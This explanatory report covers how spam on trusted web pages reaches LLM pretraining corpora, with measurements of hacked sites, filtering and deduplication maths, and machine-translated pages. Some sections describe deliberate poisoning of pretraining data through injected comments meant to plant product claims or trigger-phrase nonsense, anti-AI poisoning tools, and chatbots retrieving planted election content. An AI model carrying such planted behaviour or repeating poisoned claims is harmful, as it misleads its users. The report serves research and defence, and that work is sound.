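# Spam injected into reputable web pages as a pretraining data problem

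## How spam on trusted pages becomes training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers its archive for free. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% of them used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Developers filter the archive because it is full of pornography, error messages, menus and spam. Filters can fairly easily remove a site that contains only spam. Spam on an otherwise respectable page is harder to remove, because a filter that keeps or discards whole pages will either keep the spam or lose the good text.

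Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found a Chinese news page in the mC4 corpus with mostly normal content but gambling text at its head and tail. mC4, described by Xue, Constant and colleagues in *mT5* (2020), covers 101 languages and draws on 71 monthly Common Crawl archives. The phrase 大发快三, which Zhang and colleagues translate as "Dafa lottery game", appears 67 times on the page and has its own entry in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The page is timestamped 18 October 2019, and its address no longer works. Zhang and colleagues do not establish who put the phrase there, though either a hack or the owner selling the space would fit the pattern.

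### How the spam gets onto the page

People who inject spam into web pages usually do it to influence search engines. SEO (search engine optimization) spam is text or links meant to raise a site's search ranking rather than inform readers. Injected spam is SEO spam that someone other than the site's owner has put on a page, through a hack or an open form. Spammers look for trusted pages, which are pages on sites with a good reputation among readers, search engines or data filters, because the spam benefits from that reputation. Google generally assumes that any page on a domain, even a brand-new page, is similar in quality to the rest of the domain.

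Hacking is the most direct route. Google's spam policies distinguish page injection, where a hacker adds new pages to a site, from content injection, where a hacker alters existing ones. Page injection can go unnoticed for a long time because the existing pages may look normal. Hackers now use injection for more harmful purposes than placing gambling links. Rijo (2026), in *FBI ties SEO poisoning on hacked WordPress sites to $28 million*, reports an FBI warning that the Gootloader malware operation used more than 1,000 hacked sites to target lawyers through legal searches with little competition. The FBI advises site owners to monitor Search Console, Google's tool for seeing which searches lead to a site, for queries unrelated to their business.

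Spammers can post through open comment forms without hacking the site. A program can post thousands of comments to blogs and forums, each with a link or a search phrase in the signature. Spammers can also use hosting services that let anyone register an account and file-sharing platforms that let anyone upload a document, which puts their text under a well-known domain they have no connection to. Some site owners knowingly allow spam. Google gives the example of a medical site that hosts a third party's page about the "best casinos". This is not injected spam in the strict sense, but it poses the same problem for a data filter because the bad text is on a good site.

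Expired domains are another borderline case. When an organisation lets its web address lapse, anyone can buy it, along with the links that point to it. Google's examples include casino content on what used to be an elementary school's site. The buyer owns the site and hasn't hacked anyone, but is using a reputation that the school built. Scraper sites are the reverse case, in which the trustworthy text is stolen. They copy real articles from other sites and republish them, usually surrounded by advertising.

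Spammers also hide what they have done, and three techniques matter for training data.

- Cloaking means serving one version of a page to crawlers (the programs that download pages automatically) and another to human visitors. A script on the server checks who is asking, by the name the visitor's software gives or by its network address. Hackers often use cloaking to keep the site's owner from discovering the hack.
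- Hidden text is on the page for everyone, but in a form people cannot easily see: white letters on a white background, a font size of zero, a position off the edge of the screen.
- Doorway pages target particular, similar search queries and funnel the visitor onward to somewhere else. A spammer may make many of them, with slight variations for different cities or phrases.

Cloaked spam reaches Common Crawl if the cloaking script serves spam to all crawlers, but not if it serves spam only to Google's. Hidden text gets in more easily because Common Crawl saves a page's HTML but not its separate style files. If those files are what hide the text, the archive includes it alongside the visible text.

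### From the page to the corpus

Pipelines differ in their details and the order of their steps, but a page typically goes through these stages before it becomes training text.

1. Crawl. A crawler downloads the page. Common Crawl was fetching three to five billion addresses a month when Baack studied it, with preference for domains that many others link to, directly or at a short distance.
2. Stored HTML. The archive keeps the page's HTML in one kind of file and a ready-made plain-text version in another, mostly without images.
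3. Text extraction. A tool turns the HTML into plain text and tries to discard menus and other page furniture. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares two such tools with Common Crawl's ready-made text, and models trained on the tools' output scored at least 2.5 points higher on its main benchmark measure.
4. URL blocklist. Developers drop pages whose addresses are on lists of spam and adult sites. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an openly documented model, this is the first filter on a pool of 252.6 billion documents.
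5. Language identification. A small classifier estimates the page's language, and pages in unwanted languages, or with too uncertain a result, drop out.
6. Heuristic rules. Fixed tests remove text that is too short, too repetitive, too full of symbols, or that contains words on a banned list.
7. Quality classifier. A small model scores the document for how much it resembles text that the developers have chosen as good. For one well-known corpus, the Pile, the model text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.
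8. Deduplication. The pipeline removes exact copies and then near-copies, such as one article that appears on several domains under different headers and footers.
9. Training. The model processes the remaining text as tokens, chunks of a word or so, and learns to predict each next one. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations comes later and helps turn the result into an assistant.

Most of these stages are document-level filters, which make a single decision about a whole page. If a normal article has spam at both ends, they must keep or discard all of it. A line-level filter removes bad lines and keeps the rest, so it can cut the spam without losing the article.

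The Chinese news page passed mC4's published filtering rules. C4, mC4's English-only predecessor, removed every line that did not end in an English punctuation mark such as a full stop. A bare string of gambling phrases would often fail that test. Many languages do not use English punctuation, so Xue and colleagues replaced the rule with one for whole pages, which had to contain at least three lines of 200 or more characters. An article with three long paragraphs meets that condition whatever else is on the page. The spam may even help the page qualify, since 67 repeats of a four-character phrase make 268 characters, enough for one qualifying line if they run together.

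The other mC4 rules did not remove the spam either. One removed pages containing words from a list of bad words, but the name of the lottery game was evidently not on the list, since the page survived. Another removed lines that recurred across documents, so either the gambling lines varied from site to site or this page held the copy that was kept. The last rule dropped pages whose main language the software could not identify with at least 70% confidence, but a Chinese article surrounded by Chinese spam is easy to identify as Chinese. mC4 did not use a quality classifier.

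*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a new version of the multilingual OSCAR corpus, includes a filter that trims unbroken runs of short lines from the top and bottom of a document. The paper notes that the filter has no benefit when the first and last lines are both long. It is much better suited to menus, which are stacks of short lines, than to a block of keywords.

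A site's reputation also helps injected spam earlier in the process. Common Crawl takes more pages from domains that rank high on its link-based score, and a hacked site with many incoming links ranks high. Common Crawl chose this score partly because it considers it good at avoiding spam, and a network of junk sites that few others link to should rank low. The URL blocklist can also miss spam on hacked sites, because a respectable site's address has no obvious reason to be on it.

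### Accident, planting and retrieval

The gambling text on the Chinese page was almost certainly put there to improve search rankings, and it entered mC4 by accident. Other people place text on the web to target models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who automatically posts comments on other people's pages. This attacker has no access to the training pipeline and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. The attacker may want the model to repeat a claim or recommend a product to its future users, or may want to damage the model, for example by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense.

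Some opponents of AI serve text meant to spoil training data, but from their own servers rather than hijacked pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three of these opponents' tools. One, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The other two are tarpits, which serve crawlers an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time, so their effect on a corpus is closer to a by-product. The study found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that serve this output, and a single page, from the tarpit Nepenthes, in the public pretraining dataset FineWeb. Whether such text counts as planted or accidental depends on intent, which may not be clear from the text itself.

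News coverage often confuses retrieval with training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and read the pages they find before answering. Spam on those pages can distort the answer even if it was never in the pretraining corpus. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) covers a network of imitation local news sites in at least 14 US states, whose pages repeat that one candidate or another is "the stronger choice" on issues such as housing and taxes. The security firm VisionHeight, which discovered the network, confirmed that the AI search service Perplexity had cited one of the network's pages as the first source for an answer. Retrieval adds the page's text to what the model reads for that one reply, but does not change the model's weights. CyberScoop is therefore wrong to describe this as a way to "train the AI to retrieve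 that information".

Spam that an assistant retrieves and spam that a model trains on need different remedies. A search company can demote a spam page, and once the page is gone from the web and the search index, an assistant cannot retrieve it. According to its *Latest documentation updates*, Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers in its search results. But a model that has trained on the page keeps what it learned, and Graf and colleagues warn that repairing it may require retraining from scratch. The same page can cause both problems. The imitation news sites specifically allowed crawlers from major US AI companies, so their text could still appear in a later training corpus.

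### Presence, survival and effect

A spammed page on the web does not imply a spammed corpus, and a spammed corpus does not imply a damaged model. Graf and colleagues make the first of these gaps explicit with a formula for the inclusion probability, the chance that text inserted on a web page ends up in the finished corpus:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

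The chance that spam becomes training text is the product of three factors: the chance that an attacker can put text on a given page, the chance that the text then comes through crawling and extraction, and the chance that it then survives the filters. If any one of these is near zero, the attack fails. For example, ad networks put outsiders' content on a great many pages, but Graf and colleagues found that the main content of the ads does not appear in the plain text extracted from a crawl.

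Security researchers who scan for hacked sites and comment spam measure the first factor, presence on the web, but their counts don't show whether any crawler for a training corpus fetched the pages. In a corpus audit, someone reads or searches the finished text, as Zhang and colleagues did with mC4, and finds the spam that remains. An audit can establish that the gambling phrase appears 67 times, but not how many similar pages the filters removed or, in most cases, who wrote the spam.

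To measure how much spam survives, researchers insert known text into real pages, run the pages through a pipeline and count how much of the text remains. The result holds for that text and that pipeline, and another developer's thresholds could change it a good deal. To measure effects on models, researchers train models on data that differ only in the spam and compare their behaviour. These experiments come closest to showing cause, but training is expensive, and the models are usually far smaller than commercial ones. The largest that Graf and colleagues trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Faults in deployed models provide evidence at full scale, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Zhang and colleagues, for example, estimate from GPT-4o's vocabulary how much spam was in its training data, but they cannot check the estimate because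 OpenAI has not released the data.

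## Measurements of hacked and spammed websites

Security researchers usually measure injected spam by searching for pages that contain spam phrases, scanning sites that people have submitted for checking, or reading the logs of a spammer's own software. Their totals are good evidence that a lot of spam gets onto trusted pages. But they rarely start from a random sample of the web, so it is hard to estimate from these totals what share of the web is affected.

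### University and government sites

Liao, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Seeking Nonsense, Looking for Trouble*, looked for spam under web address endings reserved for particular kinds of organisation, such as .edu for American universities and .gov.cn for Chinese government bodies. They use the term "promotional infection" for illicit content that an outsider places on a legitimate site. In about 80% of their cases, the outsider had broken into the site. In the rest, the outsider used weaknesses such as unguarded comment forms.

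Their detector looks for semantic inconsistency, a mismatch between a site's usual subject and the text that turns up on it. A university has little reason to advertise casinos. But the word "casino" on a university site proves nothing by itself, because the university may teach casino management. The detector therefore works in four steps:

1. It picks spam terms that are far in meaning from the usual vocabulary of an address ending, using word associations learned from Wikipedia. "Casino" had a distance of 0.72 from words typical of .edu, such as "student", and the cut-off was 0.6.
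2. It searches for the term across the whole ending and notes which sites come up.
3. It searches each of those sites twice, once with the spam term and once without.
4. It counts the words in the addresses and snippets of the top ten results from each search, and measures how different the two sets of counts are.

The measure in the last step is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (V_b · V_g) / (‖V_b‖ × ‖V_g‖)

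V_b is the list of word counts from the search with the spam term, and V_g is the list from the search without it. The distance is 0 if both searches return the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common. Liao and colleagues treated a site as infected if the distance was above 0.9.

A search for "casino" on a Spring Arbor University site returned near-identical adverts full of words like "dealers" and "roulette". The site's ordinary results, about students and alumni, contained none of those words, so the distance between the two sets of results was 0.97. The same search at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, returned courses from the university's gaming institute. Those results shared words such as "education" and "university" with the rest of the site, so the distance was 0.14 and the detector classified the site as clean.

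The method works because spammers usually post similar text on many pages of a site. It would probably miss a site where someone had altered a single page.

Liao and colleagues began with 30 spam terms and collected new ones from the spam they found, ending with 597. Between August and October 2015, they ran searches on 403 domain endings from 141 countries. The searches returned about 100,000 hostnames. Their detector flagged 11,473 of these, which together contained around a million spam URLs. The team used manual checks and malware blacklists to estimate the share of wrongly flagged sites at 1.5%. The detector caught 53 infections and missed 5 in a random sample of 500 result pages.

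The team found the 100,000 hostnames by searching for spam, so the 11% figure can't be taken as the share of all such sites that carried it. For a better estimate, the last column below divides the number of infected domains by the total number of sites under each domain ending, which the team estimated from internet address records.

| Address ending | Estimated total | Examined | Infected | Infected share of total |
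|---|---|---|---|---|
| gov.cn (Chinese government) | 62,667 | 2,904 | 1,240 | 2.0% |
| edu.cn (Chinese universities) | 3,912 | 1,173 | 238 | 6.1% |
| edu.vn (Vietnamese education) | 16,148 | 2,032 | 262 | 1.6% |
| gov.in (Indian government) | 4,272 | 1,402 | 141 | 3.3% |
| .edu (US universities) | 8,955 | 2,502 | 246 | 2.7% |
| .gov (US government) | 6,251 | 1,562 | 175 | 2.8% |

These shares are closer to minimums than to best estimates, since the team examined only some of the sites. The paper also gives a figure of 12% for gov.cn and calls gov.cn the least protected ending. The 12% appears to be gov.cn's share of all infected domains in the study (1,240 of 9,734), which is high partly because there are so many gov.cn sites. Of the endings in the table, edu.cn has the highest rate.

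Gambling was the largest category of spam, both overall and on Chinese sites, while infected American sites mostly advertised unlicensed pharmacies. One gambling campaign infected the sites of 510 Chinese government agencies and 188 Chinese universities. The gambling text on the Chinese news page in mC4 fits this pattern, although the sites measured here were official sites rather than news sites.

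To see how long the spam lasted, Liao and colleagues revisited 20,000 injected pages every two days from August to November 2015. Most infections lasted 10 to 20 days, and some lasted at least a month. Spam on the California state government's domain remained for about 60 days or more. The true lifetimes were probably longer, because the team could time an infection only after finding it.

### Spam reflected by a site's own search page

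Spammers can also put text on a trusted site without breaking in or posting anything there. Many sites have a search page that repeats the visitor's query in its title or text, even if the search finds nothing. The query is part of the page's web address, so a spammer can write an address in which the query is an advert and leave links to it where search engine crawlers will find them. When a crawler follows one, the trusted site generates a page with the advert on it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, call this reflected search poisoning. The attack leaves no files on the site's server, so the owner has little to notice beyond odd entries in the visitor logs.

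Wu and colleagues looked for such pages by querying Google, Bing, Baidu and Sogou with known spam phrases. On Google they also searched for address patterns that spammers were already abusing. They trained a classifier on 3,767 hand-labelled texts to tell adverts from ordinary queries, and took new search terms from each batch of spam it identified. In under three months of searching, spread over 2022 and 2023, they found 11.9 million distinct spam texts and 13.3 million cases of poisoning. Spammers had abused 60,638 sites, including those of 854 educational institutions and 1,144 government agencies, and 2,113 of the sites were among the world's 10,000 most popular. These counts are lower bounds, because the search engines limited how many queries the team could make.

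As in the university study, the researchers searched specifically for spam, so their totals do not give an infection rate. Their searches for city names are closer to what an ordinary user would see. Of the 3,368 Chinese city names they searched for on Google, 46% returned at least one of these spam texts in the top ten results. Search engines can reduce this spam. Bing acknowledged the problem when the team reported it, and the team found far less of this spam there in November 2023 than a year earlier.

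These are the largest numbers in this area of research, but reflected spam probably supplies less training text than one would expect from them. The median advert is 46 characters long, and the adverts often appear on search pages with no results. mC4's rule on long lines would remove such a page unless it had a lot of other text.

### Scans by security companies

Sucuri, a company that cleans hacked websites, publishes the most detailed commercial figures. It runs SiteCheck, a free scanner that checks any web address a user submits. According to Sucuri's *2023 Hacked Website & Malware Threat Report* (2024), SiteCheck made 108 million scans in 2023 and detected an infection in 1.15% of them. Of the infected sites, 42.22% had SEO spam, which is about 0.5% of all scans.

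In the same report, 20.30% of the 39,594 sites that Sucuri's staff cleaned had SEO spam. The two percentages differ partly because SiteCheck examines sites from the outside. It cannot detect hidden files on a server, so visible problems such as spam make up a larger share of what it finds.

The most common type of spam in 2023 was Japanese keyword spam, which SiteCheck found on 157,723 sites and the cleaning staff found on 10.07% of theirs. In this hack, software creates thousands of Japanese-language pages on a site that may have no connection with Japan. People who click them in search results end up at shops selling counterfeit or knock-off goods.

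Sucuri's *SiteCheck Malware Trends Report 2024* reports SEO spam on 422,741 sites that year, including 117,393 with Japanese spam and 79,817 with gambling spam. Both of the latter counts are lower than in 2023, but SiteCheck made far fewer scans, about 71 million. Per million scans, the number of sites with Japanese spam rose from about 1,460 to about 1,660, and the number with gambling spam rose from about 810 to about 1,130. Some of the increase could come from better detection, or from a change in which sites people submit.

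More recent reports do not indicate a decline. Another security company, Monarx, reported in its *2025 Security Landscape Report* that the year's eight most common attack sequences all belonged to the Japanese spam family. In November 2025 Sucuri described online casino spam as one of the most common types of spam on infected sites. It had already reported gambling campaigns aimed at South-East Asian audiences in 2024.

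The scan rates could be too high or too low for the web as a whole. People are more likely to submit a site if they suspect a problem, which pushes the rate up, but SiteCheck imitates an ordinary visitor, so it can miss spam that a cloaking script shows only to crawlers. Sucuri warns that its 2023 data do not represent the entire web.

Many hacks also add no text that a language model would be trained on. In 2024, 74.7% of the infected sites had malicious code or redirects, and 38.4% had SEO spam (a site can have both). Text extraction discards most code, so the number of hacked sites is much higher than the number that would add spam text to training data.

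### The Gootloader notice

Gootloader, the malware operation that targeted lawyers through search results, combined malicious code with spam text. The FBI describes Gootloader's use of hacked sites in a notice of 16 November 2026, *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access*. Besides the 1,000 or more hacked WordPress sites, the FBI had identified 216 domains controlled by Gootloader's administrator. Some of the hacked sites contained hidden links with phrases people might search for, such as "Zoning Government Definition" and "When Was Divorce Legalized in Korea".

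Phrases like these are harder to filter out than gambling spam. They contain no drug or casino names, so a banned-word list would not catch them. They would also look much less out of place on a law firm's site than an advert for slot machines would.

A larger number in press coverage of the case counts infections of victims' computers, not websites. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 of these infections since 2018. The FBI's count of 1,000 sites comes from an investigation into one operation, so it is useful as a documented case of hidden text on hacked sites but does not help estimate how common such text is.

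### AI-written form spam

SentinelOne's *AkiraBot*, a security report from April 2025, describes a spam program that promotes a dubious SEO service. The program submits messages through sites' contact forms and chat windows without breaking into the sites. It copies text from the target site and passes it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which writes a message that mentions what the site is about. SentinelOne obtained the program's files, including logs that list more than 420,000 targeted domains. The logs from January 2025 record more than 80,000 successes and about 11,000 failures.

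A logged success means that the program sent a message, which may never have appeared on a public page. Messages sent through a contact form normally go to the site's owner. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* describes the program as filling comment sections, but SentinelOne's account is mostly about contact forms and chat. SentinelOne found some of the messages in Google's results, along with a public comment from 2023 that matched the program's templates. Crawlers can therefore reach some of this spam, but probably on far fewer than 80,000 sites.

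AkiraBot writes a separate message for each site, which matters more than how much it has posted. Older comment spam repeats the same template on thousands of sites, so deduplication can remove it. SentinelOne warns that separately written messages are harder for spam filters to recognise, and they should also be harder for deduplication to catch.

### How much of this a crawler would collect

The spam pages counted in these studies would be a small share of a web crawl. Baack puts one month of Common Crawl at three to five billion addresses. If Common Crawl had fetched all of the roughly one million spam addresses that Liao and colleagues found, they would have made up 0.02% to 0.03% of a month's crawl, and the 13.3 million reflected cases would have made up about 0.3% to 0.4%. Neither study covers all injected spam, so the real total is higher. Spam could also make up a large share of the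 text in one language or on one topic.

Crawl timing somewhat reduces the amount of spam captured. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which hacked sites took a median of about 15 days to recover from this kind of spam. If a crawler visits a page once a month at a random time, spam that stays up for 15 days has about an even chance of being captured. The chance is lower for newly created spam pages, because the crawler first has to find a link to them. Spam that a crawler has saved stays in the archive even if the owner later cleans the site.

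The type of spam also affects how easily it can be filtered. More than half of the SEO spam infections that Sucuri categorised in 2023 were doorways, which a document-level filter can drop whole. Hidden text on genuine pages is harder to filter, and SiteCheck found it on 114,318 sites in 2024. Yang, Wang and colleagues note in *Scalable Detection of Promotional Website Defacements in Black Hat SEO Campaigns* that spammers often obscure the descriptions of illicit products to avoid detection, which would also help the text get past a banned-word list.

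Cloaking is the biggest uncertainty. Liao et al. and Wu et al. took their data from search engines, so they counted text that the search engines' crawlers had received. Sucuri's scanner requests pages as an ordinary visitor would. None of the three tested what Common Crawl's crawler, which identifies itself as CCBot, receives from the same pages.

What Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, receives from a hacked page probably varies from one hack to another, since some cloaking scripts may single out Google's crawler. Gootloader filtered visitors by country, referring page, cookie or network address. Crawlers usually arrive with no cookie and no referring page, so CCBot would get whatever the operators chose to show such visitors.

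The gambling text in mC4 shows that some spam on trusted pages does reach Common Crawl. It does not settle the question about cloaking, because nobody can now check whether human visitors saw the same text. Researchers could get a better answer by taking pages where Google's results show spam and looking up the copies that CCBot saved at about the same time in Common Crawl's archive. If most of those copies were clean, cloaking would be keeping much of this spam out of training data, and the search-based counts would overstate the problem for language models.

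## Studies of copied, machine-translated and mass-produced pages

A spammer who can't get into a trusted site can copy its articles instead. Scraper sites use software that watches other sites for new articles, downloads them and pastes the text into a template. Besides adverts, the template may contain links and search phrases that promote another site. Aggregators work in a similar way, but some have permission to republish, or show only an extract and credit the source.

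After text extraction, nine-tenths of a scraped page may be genuine journalism, so a document-level filter is likely to keep it, as it would a hacked news page. But the corpus probably also contains the original article, so developers may still be able to remove the copy through deduplication.

Some scrapers now rewrite the articles they copy. The Miami radio station WLRN (2026) reported that the editor and reporters of the South Florida Standard, a local news site, were AI inventions with fake photographs. Their bylines appeared on articles that the site had taken from real outlets and rewritten with AI. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) described a similar business in Michigan called Prism. The four-person startup behind it planned to create hundreds of local news and hobby sites, automate the writing and make money from advertising. Prism's software mostly summarises other outlets' stories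 and introduces new errors, such as an article that put Traverse City in the wrong part of the state.

AI-written sites are cheap to run in bulk. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one group with more than 200 of them. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had identified 1,121 AI-generated sites by November 2024, according to *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024). The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* reports that NewsGuard's count had reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages by March 2026, up from 49 in 2023. NewsGuard can only count the sites it finds, so some of the growth may come from more searching.

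### What deduplication does to the copies

Exact deduplication removes a page only if its text is identical to another page's. One added advert is enough to defeat it. Most pipelines therefore also look for near-duplicates, often with a method called MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give the settings for FineWeb, an English corpus that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl:

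1. Split each document into all its overlapping five-word sequences.
2. Turn every sequence into a number with a hash function, and record the smallest number. Repeat with 112 different hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
3. Divide the signature into 14 buckets of eight numbers.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket.
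5. Join the matches into clusters, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together. Keep one document from each cluster at random.

The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of five-word sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. For any one hash function, s is also the chance that their smallest numbers agree. The chance of a match is then:

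P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article of 1,000 words and five scraper sites copy it in full. One copy is clean, and the other four carry different amounts of spam, with different wording on each site. If no five-word sequence repeats within a page, the formula gives roughly these results:

| Page | Added spam | Similarity to the original | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
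| Copy 1 | none | 1.00 | 100% |
| Copy 2 | 100 words | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| Copy 3 | 250 words | 0.80 | 92% |
| Copy 4 | 500 words | 0.67 | 43% |
| Copy 5 | 1,000 words | 0.50 | 5% |

The original and copies 1 to 3 are likely to form one cluster, while copies 4 and 5 count as unique. The pipeline keeps one page from the cluster at random, so it has a 50% chance of keeping copy 2 or copy 3 and dropping both clean versions. It keeps copies 4 and 5 either way. Spam's share of the words rises from 24% across the six original pages to between 33% and 37% across the three that remain, depending on which page the pipeline keeps from the cluster.

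The numbers are invented, but near-duplicate matching generally removes the copies closest to the original, which have the least spam. The total amount of spam still falls, in this example from 1,850 words to between 1,500 and 1,750.

Rewriting makes the copies even harder to match. If software replaces one word in ten at random, only 59% of the five-word sequences stay intact. The similarity falls to 0.42 and the chance of a match to about 1%, even with no spam added.

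MinHash works much better on spam that comes from a template. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists placeholder SEO text repeated across websites among the content MinHash is best at finding. This applies when the whole page is repetitive. If a spammer adds the same 1,000-word block to two unrelated 1,000-word articles, the pages have a similarity of only 0.33, and MinHash will almost never match them.

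The size of a dataset limits how many pages a pipeline can compare. RefinedWeb split Common Crawl into 100 parts and deduplicated each one separately, because deduplicating everything at once would have taken too many resources. If the six pages in the example were assigned to parts at random, there would be an 86% chance that no two landed in the same part. Deduplication would still shrink large groups of duplicates, because each part would contain many pages from the group.

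Some pipelines remove repeated passages rather than whole pages. *CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that removes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text in a crawl. It ignores capital letters, punctuation and the values of digits when it compares paragraphs, so copies of a spam paragraph that differ only in the phone number still match. The last stage of deduplication in *Olmo 3* removes repeated stretches of 500 bytes, or about 80 English words.

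Cutting repeated passages can remove a spam block that appears on many sites. But a scraped page often combines a copied article with unique spam, so the same method could cut the article and leave the spam. This may do less harm if a quality filter runs afterwards, because spam is easier to detect without good text around it.

### The FineWeb experiments and later practice

Penedo and colleagues tested how far deduplication should go. They first deduplicated all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots against one another, from newest to oldest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on a sample of 350 billion of those tokens did little better on benchmarks than one trained on text with no deduplication.

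To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived from a 2013 crawl, and another on 171 billion tokens of the text that the process had removed, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. They looked at both sets and found more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the surviving text.

This is probably because good pages tend to stay online. A respectable page from 2013 was probably still there in later crawls, so the pipeline kept a newer copy and removed the old one. Junk that had disappeared from the web, or whose text kept changing, had no newer copy to match. The corpus still contained each good page once, alongside a great deal of junk that also appeared once.

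Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results, matching RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues then tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each repeated line, but all four made the models worse. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

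These experiments show that deduplication can raise the proportion of junk in the remaining text, but they don't measure injected spam. Keyword lists and adverts could come from hacked sites, scrapers or ordinary bad websites. The models had 1.71 billion parameters, and the comparison of kept and removed text used only one old crawl of English pages.

They also don't describe what every developer does now. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the approach to other languages, deduplicates across all crawls within each language. It records how many documents were in each cluster of duplicates, so that developers can later repeat some of the documents it kept. The *Olmo 3* pipeline removes exact copies within each crawl, which removed 24% of documents, and then across all crawls, which removed 43% of the rest.

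Deduplicating within each crawl still lets a page that stays online enter the corpus many times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles that inherits FineWeb's method. Keeping one article per web address would reduce it to 58 million. Nearly all the repeats are in English, where 79 million articles would become 21 million, an average of almost four copies per address. Spam that stays on a page for years would be repeated in the same way.

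### Machine-translated pages

A translated copy shares almost no five-word sequences with its original, so the methods above can't match the two. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for translations by meaning instead. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. Its makers used a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, whatever their language, and paired the close neighbours.

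Thompson and colleagues merged these pairs into larger groups. If an English sentence matched one in Spanish and another in Portuguese, all three went into one group. This gave them 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of the sentences belonged to groups that covered at least three languages. They call such sentences multi-way parallel.

The 57.1% is a share of the sentences that had at least one translation, not of all sentences on the web. Of the distinct English sentences in the crawls, 9.4% had a translation, as did 17.5% of the French ones. These figures count both originals and their translations, and many of the English sentences were originals.

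The evidence for machine translation comes mainly from the quality of the translations. Thompson and colleagues scored a million sentence pairs for each of eight language directions with CometQE, software that estimates how good a translation is. Pairs from groups of only two languages averaged 74.5, and pairs from groups of eight or more averaged 68.3. The score fell in all eight directions and for sentences of different lengths. Human translators have no obvious reason to do worse work on a text because it has been translated into more languages, whereas a cheap automatic system can translate a text into many languages at once.

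The content also changed as the number of languages rose. English sentences in groups of two languages averaged 104 characters, compared with 60 in groups of eight or more. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share they labelled "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% to 40.1%.

Thompson and colleagues then searched the web for 100 of the widely translated sentences on that topic. The great majority came from low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The English had none of the usual signs of translation, so the articles were probably first written in English. They concluded that publishers write low-quality English articles for advertising revenue, then machine-translate them into many languages to earn more.

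The quality scores are strong evidence of bulk machine translation. The evidence for an advertising motive is much weaker. It comes from 100 sentences on one topic, which reveal little about the rest, and the paper describes the motive only as likely. Some machine translation comes from ordinary site owners who install a translation plug-in. Two biases in the method could also inflate the result. The model that paired the sentences favours machine translations over human ones, and Common Crawl follows links between language versions of the same page.

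The consequences are greatest for languages with little text online. The average sentence belonged to a group covering 4.0 languages in the ten languages with the most text in the collection, and 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in such languages. However, they could calculate the share of translated sentences for only 54 of the 90 languages, and the missing 36 are the smallest. People can check this more directly by reading samples of multilingual corpora.

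Thompson and colleagues suggest using the number of languages a sentence appears in as a warning sign of poor text. *FineWeb2* deduplicates each language separately, so this step doesn't compare a page with its translations.

### How much web text AI now writes

The crawls used in that study ended before ChatGPT was released. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They estimate that about 24% of such pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

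The share of pages that a detector flags can be far from the true share, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. A simple correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of AI text that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of human text that it wrongly flags. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model for the same purpose and let the error rates differ by language and page type.

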